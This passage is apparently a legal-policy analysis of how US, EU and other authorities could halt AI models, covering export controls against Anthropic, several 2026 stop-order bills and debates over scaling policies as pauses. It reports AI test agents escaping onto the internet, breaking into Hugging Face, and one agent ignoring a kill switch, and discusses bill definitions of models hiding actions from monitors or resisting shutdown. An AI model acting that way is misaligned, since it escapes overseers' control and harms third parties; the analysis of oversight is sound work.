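Export control law covers goods, software and technology that go to foreigners. The regulations also count releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The legal dispute is over whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreign customer types a question and receives an answer.

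Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its answers and access to it. The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem. The answers are a more promising target because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a working cyberattack might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or specify which controlled items they would help anyone build.

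The remaining question is whether the department can restrict access, and its own past practice suggests it cannot. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

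The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which somebody sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If a foreign laboratory can recover much of a model's ability through its public interface, access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

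The letter's worldwide scope is a separate weakness. The military-intelligence rule applies to listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also covered Canadians and the French. The department could argue that a Chinese intelligence service can easily open an account through a company in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to impose a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

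Under the existing rules, the argument that access is an export looks like the weaker one, though no court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, a company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). It dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Another plaintiff would face an obstacle because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. The plaintiff would have to show that the department had gone beyond its statutory powers altogether or had violated the Constitution.

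### A halt without a published standard

Even if the order was lawful, the department had issued it without publishing a test for dangerous models or giving Anthropic a formal hearing. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether other public models had the same capability, what would justify lifting the requirement, and whether the department had followed the Act's interagency and public notice process. Kessler later told the committee that "is informed" letters did not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

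The case for acting this way is that public rulemaking takes months and, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, a government cannot take back a capability that has spread. An official who waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may therefore act too late. Sacks's account also suggests that Anthropic had an informal chance to respond before the letter arrived.

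Hoefer's larger point is that officials never chose between two standards. A government can restrict a model only when it lets an adversary do something new, or restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if other available models have it too. Anthropic's defence works only under the first standard. The second is easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every rival model can do, but it could cover nearly every leading model. The government could measure capabilities, since CAISI was already testing models before release, but it had no published rule linking particular test results to particular restrictions.

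The secrecy also made it hard to rule out bad motives. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. The government may have acted only because of the security risk, but it stated no criteria, so Anthropic could not show that officials had treated it differently from its competitors. Allied governments knew no more, even though some relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the French politician Bruno Retailleau warning that a country dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight".

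A surprise order can be justified for the first few days if officials honestly fear an attack. The case for secrecy weakens quickly after that, because the company already knows what it is accused of. Written reasons and a hearing within a week would have been a small burden on the government. The European Commission must give a company such a hearing if it uses its Article 93 powers in an emergency. Anthropic did not oppose a government power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress later drafted stop-order bills.

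### How the two halts began and ended

Both governments could halt a service within hours because neither had to go to court first. Neither law required an off switch, but both companies could already block users on their own servers. The extent of each shutdown depended on which users the company could tell apart. OpenAI could block only Italy because internet addresses give a rough idea of location. They do not show nationality, so Anthropic cut off Americans too when it received the American letter. If Anthropic builds a reliable nationality check, the same letter would let it keep offering a dangerous model to everyone in the United States who passes the check.

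Neither order had an end date, but negotiations ended both halts within a month. The companies had strong reasons to settle. OpenAI was losing a national market, and Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion, was preparing to go public. The governments were also under pressure. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had called for the American restrictions to end, and a long ban could have damaged confidence in the country's AI industry.

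Italy published its conditions with deadlines, so outsiders could check whether OpenAI had met them. The American terms referred to standards that nobody had yet written. Vague terms make it easier for officials to reimpose controls, but companies and customers cannot tell what would lead them to do so.

### The four test situations

If a developer's tests show partway through training that its model can help with a biological weapon, export control law gives the Commerce Department only indirect power to stop the run. The department could require a licence for foreign employees to work with the weights, and the regulations have a separate rule for exports that might contribute to biological weapons. A licence requirement could badly disrupt a company with many foreign researchers, but staff who were citizens or permanent residents could finish the run. The department would also have to learn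 of the test result. Just Security notes that President Trump rescinded a Biden-era scheme for Commerce to collect safety test results, and the framework that replaced it is voluntary.

The June order shows what the law could do if a hosted model helped an attacker break into a hospital. BIS could send a letter the same day, and an American developer would have to obey it for foreign customers everywhere, whereas a European withdrawal applies only within the EU. But the law offers little against an American attacker using an American account, and the department would need to connect the incident to a foreign risk. The law probably would not cover a purely Chinese model on Chinese servers.

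Export control law does little once a developer has released a model's weights, because the regulations generally exempt published software and technology. Before release, the department has a stronger legal position than it had against Anthropic, because a foreigner who downloads the weights receives the technology itself. A developer could still argue that the exemption or the First Amendment protects the act of publishing.

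To halt all developers at once, BIS could send a letter to every leading American company. It would need to find an unacceptable risk for each company's models, and the letters would restrict foreign access but not training. Until the companies could verify users' nationality, though, the letters might stop them from releasing new models anywhere. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a general control based on technical parameters, using a classification that the regulations reserve for newly controlled items. Such a rule would come closer to a class-wide pause on release than anything in SB 53 or the EU AI Act, but it would depend on the same untested claim that access to a hosted model is an export.

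## United States federal bills that would create a stop order

The Commerce Department had to rely on export law against Anthropic in June 2026 because Congress had never passed a statute that let an official halt an AI model. Members of Congress had been proposing such powers since 2023, and by December 2026 three bills and one company's private draft included them, each with a different trigger.

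### Testing as a condition of release, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Their proposal was only an outline, and no licensing law followed. On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938).

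The bill would require developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists what the tests would look for, including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and "scheming behavior". Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

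A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The U.S. Senate text defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, so the ban would apply while the developer still held the only copies. But the bill only requires developers to take part in the tests, and a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly in them. The Energy Department would also have to draft a plan for permanent federal oversight, and could consider nationalisation as one option.

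### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Like SB 1047, it would require that AI systems can be stopped, but it would also authorize officials to order a stop, which SB 1047 did not.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. Its duties apply to companies that run such a system, offer it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A cloud company that resells another developer's model could meet these tests. A start-up releasing its first model might not, however dangerous the model is, because it would have no revenue from the previous year. The Cybersecurity and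 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would have to update the definitions within 90 days and could change them to cover such companies.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, end access for everyone, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The list of required controls does not mention training.

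Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The others do not require harm: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, meaning the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this last definition could cover a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files while trying to tidy them.

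After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that a covered incident has occurred and order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a full shutdown. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because officials must wait for an incident, but broader because most of the listed incidents need not be catastrophic.

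The company must obey the order while contesting it. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. It can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no maximum length for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

Ordinary violations could cost a company $2 million a day, and defying an order could cost $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. However, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery, so a switch that failed in an emergency might bring no penalty if the company repaired it in that time.

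### Whether the bill covers the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test of how well the company's models could hack. They ran on one of its GPT models and an unreleased model. More than 1,000 agents had found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

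OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) presented the two events together. But the bill's text is stamped 13 July, before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the drafters were not responding to the breach.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would apply to a similar incident, because the agents were using an unreleased model and a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

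The bill arguably covers OpenAI's unreleased systems. It defines a covered system by its computing cost alone, and the condition about offering a system to third parties appears only in the definition of the company. OpenAI would probably meet that condition because it sells access to other models.

The testing exclusion is harder for the government to overcome. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying that the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation". The government could argue that this was not red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing "in a controlled environment", because nobody controlled the environment once the agents had reached another company's servers. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define or limit to controlled environments, and OpenAI's evaluation fits that phrase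 fairly well. A court might still decide that hacking another company's servers is not testing, and the bill's purpose supports that reading, but a company facing a fine of $20 million a day would surely contest it.

Lieu and Moran could fix this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment. Companies deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and without some exclusion they would have to report it every time they succeeded. Even with the narrower exclusion, the Secretary could have acted only after someone had noticed the breach.

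### The FRONTIER Act and the power of the states

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a risk-based national framework. Most of the bill resembles SB 53, with annual independent audits added, but section 8 would also create a detailed stop power.

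The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

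The word "imminent" limits this power less than it seems to. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Much like SB 53, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk must therefore be present or impending, but the harm could be years away. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon poses that risk as soon as somebody might obtain it. Canada's lapsed bill, by contrast, required the harm itself to be imminent.

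Some of the evidence would come from licensed outside verifiers, who would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier.

Section 8 would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could argue that it may still send export letters like the one to Anthropic, because they rest on a different ground, the danger that foreign military intelligence will use the model.

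Section 9 would override some state laws in exchange for federal rules. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent verification or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as the intended targets. General laws would still apply, so California could probably continue its unfair-business suit against OpenAI.

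The list does not include orders to stop a model, and the exclusivity clause in section 8 binds only federal officials. A state could therefore argue that the emergency power California's agencies proposed in November would survive. But California's proposal depends on rapid incident reports and outside verifiers, and section 9 would bar the state from requiring either. State officials would then lose their best means of learning when to order a stop. State attorneys general could opt in to receive some of the federal reports, which would make up for part of that loss. A developer could also ask a court to find that a state halt conflicted with the federal scheme, and the outcome would be uncertain.

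According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the bill grew out of a June 2026 draft that would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. That wording would have been a more direct obstacle to a state order halting a training run. Trahan has since moved the other way, releasing a summary on 19 November that proposes keeping state laws that protect the public more than the federal rules do and overriding only weaker ones. She had not published matching bill text by 26 November. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling.

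### Anthropic's draft and the judge

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the risk would have to come from a cyberattack, the creation of biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. The published accounts do not mention chemical or nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

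Commerce officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* concludes that Commerce would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. The ban on suspensions by other agencies is incompatible with the Homeland Security power in the Kill Switch Act. The draft would probably also prevent another letter like the one that took Anthropic's own models offline, unless Commerce could persuade a court that a licence requirement is not a suspension.

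Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each developer and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the draft would apply only to companies that develop very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

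Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). His comparison is supported by the draft's requirement that Commerce get a court order to stop a model. The delay might be short, since a court can issue a temporary order within a day or so. The larger difference is that Commerce would have to gather convincing evidence before the model was stopped, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could stop the model on a preliminary determination and defend the decision later.

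An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the draft implements the framework the company published in June and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", and Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's test was whether a federal law was at least as rigorous as its own proposal. The draft is consistent with the June position by that test, but the test makes Anthropic's own proposal the standard for deciding when federal law should override state law.

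### A ban on superintelligence and a pause with no end date

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September 2026, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would create a class-wide pause. No American legislature had seriously considered such a pause since the 2023 letter calling for one.

The pause would begin under the law itself, without requiring an incident, test result or finding. It would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, or deploy unreleased ones. Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* reports an exception for work that removes dangerous capabilities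 or disables a system. Models already on sale could stay online, but a company wanting to retrain one to correct bad medical advice would apparently have to wait.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. A president could therefore lengthen the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing minimal rules. Congress could also prolong it by withholding money. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before deploying them.

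The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The House bill refers to AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, which is narrower and less likely to describe models already on sale.

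Other parts of the bill could still apply to current models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Existing models have some of these abilities to some degree, so the number of products that had to change would depend on how the department measured them. The department could order a system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

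Decision-makers who recklessly broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other staff could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets. The sponsors modelled the prison term on the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the bill in a statement, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had praised the Kill Switch Act, wanted "a more measured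 approach".

Sanders had proposed a less direct pause in March with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. Developers could keep training in their existing centres.

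### The case against a government kill switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The risk of misuse by officials is serious, because an administration could use a vague power to punish a company that had criticised it or to favour a competitor. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the June order had already raised concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene.

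Officials have already shut down models without a law written for that purpose, so a stop-order power with limits should be compared with the improvised one they used in June. The FRONTIER Act does well in this comparison because it requires written reasons, puts the burden of proof on the government and makes every order expire. The Kill Switch Act does less well because the Secretary who issued an order also decides the first appeal and can reject it by doing nothing. Anthropic's draft protects companies best against misuse, but it would make the response slower.

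A criminal or foreign government that broke into a developer's systems could also use the switch to turn off a model that hospitals or security teams relied on. None of these proposals would give the government its own remote control, though, and hosted services can already cut off users. A subtler attack would be to provoke a model into an incident so that officials shut it down for everybody. The Kill Switch Act's power to suspend one account, together with the proportionality requirement, would give officials a better response to this than a complete shutdown.

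A switch may also fail. According to Tom's Hardware, one OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch during the summer's incidents, and staff had to stop it manually. Opponents can fairly say that a legal power is of little use if the switch does not work, though this is also a reason to require companies to test it. The Kill Switch Act would have officials verify that a company had carried out an order, but it does not expressly require drills beforehand.

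TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that shutting down a model under the Kill Switch Act would also interrupt the businesses built on it. The Act's provisions on backups and earlier versions would help a company that had prepared for an interruption. But customers would be notified only after the order, so a hospital without a fallback could lose a tool that day. Customers of Fable 5 lost access in the same way in June, when no law required anyone to plan for them.

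### Where the proposals stood at the start of December 2026

| | Who stops a model | Condition | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | The law bars release | Developer does not take part in testing | Until it complies | Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | No limit | House Homeland Security Committee |
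| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Secretary | Present or impending catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage | Not reported | Private draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | The law itself, then a new department | None for the pause | Until the department is staffed and has issued rules | Senate Commerce and House Oversight committees |

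Neither chamber has passed any of these bills, and all of them lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could still pass the Kill Switch Act before then. If it lapses, he is better placed than most sponsors to bring it back, because House Democrats, who take the majority in January, have elected him chair of their caucus. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the new majority's agenda. President Trump remains an obstacle to both, since he has resisted calls for more oversight and his Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before release.

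Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a Punchbowl report, attributes the bill's delay to disagreements with Anthropic and describes a dispute over giving the Commerce Department injunction powers.

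### The four test situations

If a developer's tests show during training that its model can help with a biological weapon, the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security no grounds to act, because a test result is not an incident. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent even though the model was still inside the company. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and would let the Secretary suspend the training run if someone reported the result. The Sanders-Casar bill would make the run illegal during the pause whatever the tests showed, and the ban on precursor capabilities could apply afterwards.

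If a hosted model helps an attacker break into a hospital, and patients are harmed but fewer than ten die, the Kill Switch Act is the most useful of the four proposals. Its examples of loss of control include a model acting against its developer's instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. The government could argue that a model told to refuse hacking requests had done this. The developer would answer that the model had no goal of its own and was pursuing the attacker's. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would require evidence of a much larger danger, such as a method that worked against hundreds of hospitals. The Sanders-Casar pause would leave the model online, and the new department might not yet have anyone to issue an order.

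The FRONTIER Act could block the release of model weights in advance, since its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy. Anthropic's draft would let a judge do the same. The Kill Switch Act might not cover a developer that only publishes model weights, because it applies to companies that offer systems through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The Sanders-Casar pause would apparently make it illegal for anyone in the United States to fine-tune a downloaded model above the threshold, but officials would have great difficulty finding people who did so on their own machines.

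Only the Sanders-Casar bill would stop all developers within reach of American law at once. The FRONTIER Act would require a finding about each model, Anthropic's draft would require a court case, and the Kill Switch Act would require an incident at each company. For developers beyond the reach of American law, the Sanders-Casar bill relies on diplomacy and export controls.

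## Whether a power over one model amounts to a pause option

Almost all of these laws and bills allow someone to act against a single model. The table compares them on the four test situations: a training run in which tests show the model can help with a biological weapon, a hosted model that helps an attacker break into a hospital, a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded, and a six-month halt for every developer.

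| Law or bill | Who decides | Model in training | Hosted model | Released weights | All developers at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force); RAISE Act as amended, New York (from January 2027) | Developer, through its own framework | Halt only if the framework promises one | Penalty if the developer breaks its framework | Nothing after release | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | No order | Restriction, withdrawal or recall within the EU | Provider's own downloads only | No |
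| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer; Commission checks afterwards | Must not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable | Must restrict or withdraw on the same test | Works only before release | No |
| Interim Measures, China (in force) | Regulators | No power | Suspension for breaking the rules | Suspension of public services built on the weights | Can hold up new launches but not training |
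| AI Basic Act, South Korea (in force) | Science minister | Order if the developer neglects a duty | Order if the developer neglects a duty | Order to the developer only | No |
| GDPR, EU (in force) | National data authority | Can bar unlawful use of personal data | Same power, used in Italy | No effect on copies | No |
| Export controls, United States (in force) | Commerce Department | Can restrict foreign staff | Licence requirement for foreign users, used against Anthropic | Little after release | Possible limit on foreign access, untested |
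| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Developer, then a judge | Halt if the developer's protocol called for one | Court order after a breach | Ban on dangerous releases | No |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Canada (lapsed) | Innovation minister | No power | Order if harm was imminent | Orders to businesses using the model | No |
| California agencies' plan (proposal) | State officials | Order if the threat is imminent | Order if the threat is imminent | Outside copies hard to disable | Possible cap on automated AI research |
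| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | No power | Order after an incident | May not apply | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary | Can suspend the run | Can suspend if the risk is catastrophic | Can block release | Needs a finding about each model |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Suspension if the danger is imminent | Suspension if the danger is imminent | Can block release | Needs a court case each time |
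| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | The law itself, then a new department | Run illegal during the pause | Existing models stay online | Retraining illegal but hard to police | Yes, until the department has staff and rules |

Officials have the most power over hosted models and the least over training. Of the laws in force, only South Korea's would let an official halt a training run over a safety duty, and the minister would first have to show that the developer had broken that duty. A European data authority could also interrupt training, but only to protect personal data.

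Under the two state laws and the Code of Practice, the developer decides whether the condition for stopping has been met. Elsewhere an official or judge decides, and nearly always needs evidence about a particular company or model.

No enacted text lets anyone stop every developer from training. China's regulators could withhold approval from new chatbots, and the US Commerce Department might write a general export rule that delayed releases, but training could continue either way. Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop training across the industry, and Congress has not passed it.

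*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the seven fully specified how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve, or when a system could restart. The paper covers stopping systems already in operation, so its count is little evidence about moratoria on training. But a government that cannot specify when one model may restart would have the same problem in a pause covering many models.

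### Thresholds as a conditional pause

Hubinger argues in *RSPs are pauses done right* that a threshold that triggers a stop is already a pause, with the condition for ending it set in advance. He expected company policies to come first and governments to turn them into binding law. For models that might be able to seize control, the law would eventually require developers to show that they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden intentions. A company that could not do this would have to stop scaling and move its researchers onto the problem.

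A law of this kind could pause a whole class of models without an order from any official. If nobody can pass the required test, every developer that reaches the threshold has to stop there. Hubinger acknowledged that some people want a permanent stop, and thought the most likely way to get one was through thresholds "essentially impossible to meet".

Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, suggested a variant in which governments limit how fast the compute behind leading models can grow. If the largest permitted run doubled every year, for example, a developer that wanted to train with ten times today's maximum would have to wait a little over three years. He guessed, without offering a calculation, that very good company policies, properly carried out, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He thought a global, lasting and enforced pause would reduce the risk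 further, but a pause on large training runs in the West alone could backfire, because chip production would continue, so developers could catch up quickly afterwards, and some work would move to countries with laxer rules.

The weakness of this reading is that it depends on who sets the threshold. Hubinger imagined a condition that the developer could not relax. Under SB 53, the developer writes the condition and can delete it. Under the Code of Practice, a company cannot edit the rule on whether to proceed, but it still defines its own risk tiers. Company policies have also become less strict about pausing. A commenter on Hubinger's post points out that Anthropic's first policy ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, while the second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold first. The same commenter quotes an interview in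 which Karnofsky, who had sketched an ideal pause in 2023, denied that the policies were ever a promise to pause "no matter what everyone else is doing".

Hubinger can reply that his plan always included compulsory rules, so broken or weakened promises do not refute it. In early 2025, another commenter accepted a version of this, writing that voluntary policies were not pauses done right but that policies imposed through international regulation might roughly be. The commenter doubted that durable American rules would arrive soon and worried that the EU had too little leverage over technology companies to fill the gap.

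I would put most weight on the question of who controls the condition.

A threshold works as a pause only if someone other than the developer sets it, and no AI law enacted so far requires a stop when a model reaches a capability threshold set this way.

### Continuing as the default

Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* argues that responsible scaling policies would teach governments to treat continued development as normal. A law that lets developers proceed once they have tested a model and added protections rests on the assumption that some protection will be good enough. Under such a law, the developer needs no permission to continue, while a regulator who wants a halt has to explain what is wrong with a particular model.

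Some reasons for a pause do not concern any particular model. Suppose every developer has passed its tests, but officials conclude that testing methods have fallen behind and nobody can predict what the next generation of models will be able to do. The European Commission would have no finding to make against any developer, although the officials' worry applies equally to all of them. One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that passing a test for every danger anyone has thought of does not rule out the others, and that developers should pause when they cannot estimate what remains. Another was unwilling to rule out a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each tenfold increase in compute, or an expected 80 million deaths. The second commenter based that figure on distrust of everyone's intuitions rather than on a measurement, and a threshold law does not let regulators act on such distrust.

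Campos also objected to what he called the white knight clause in METR's original recipe, which would let a careful company keep developing dangerous AI if it feared that less careful companies would develop it first. The company would have to justify itself to its board, its employees and the state. Campos thought the clause made the commitment meaningless, because every company considers itself one of the good ones. He expected policymakers to accept a weak version of the policies, since they could then believe that they need not choose between capability and safety. He would have welcomed an extremely ambitious version in law.

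Much of this forecast has held up in California and New York, where large developers write their own thresholds and neither state's law bans dangerous releases. Campos was less convincing when he warned that legislators would have too little time to correct a weak law. Hubinger replied that AI's growing economic importance would keep creating new chances to legislate. In 2026 alone, members of Congress introduced three bills that would stop AI development or let officials order a stop, but Congress had passed none of them by December.

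A power over one model can also have wider effects than Campos's argument suggests. If researchers find an attack that defeats the safeguards of every leading model, the same evidence supports an order against each developer. Under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary could issue ten provisional orders in a day and halt ten companies for 45 days. But the Secretary would need a determination about each model, and each company could demand its own hearing. Officials who were only uncertain about the next generation of models would still have no grounds for an order.

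### Off switches and compute records as groundwork

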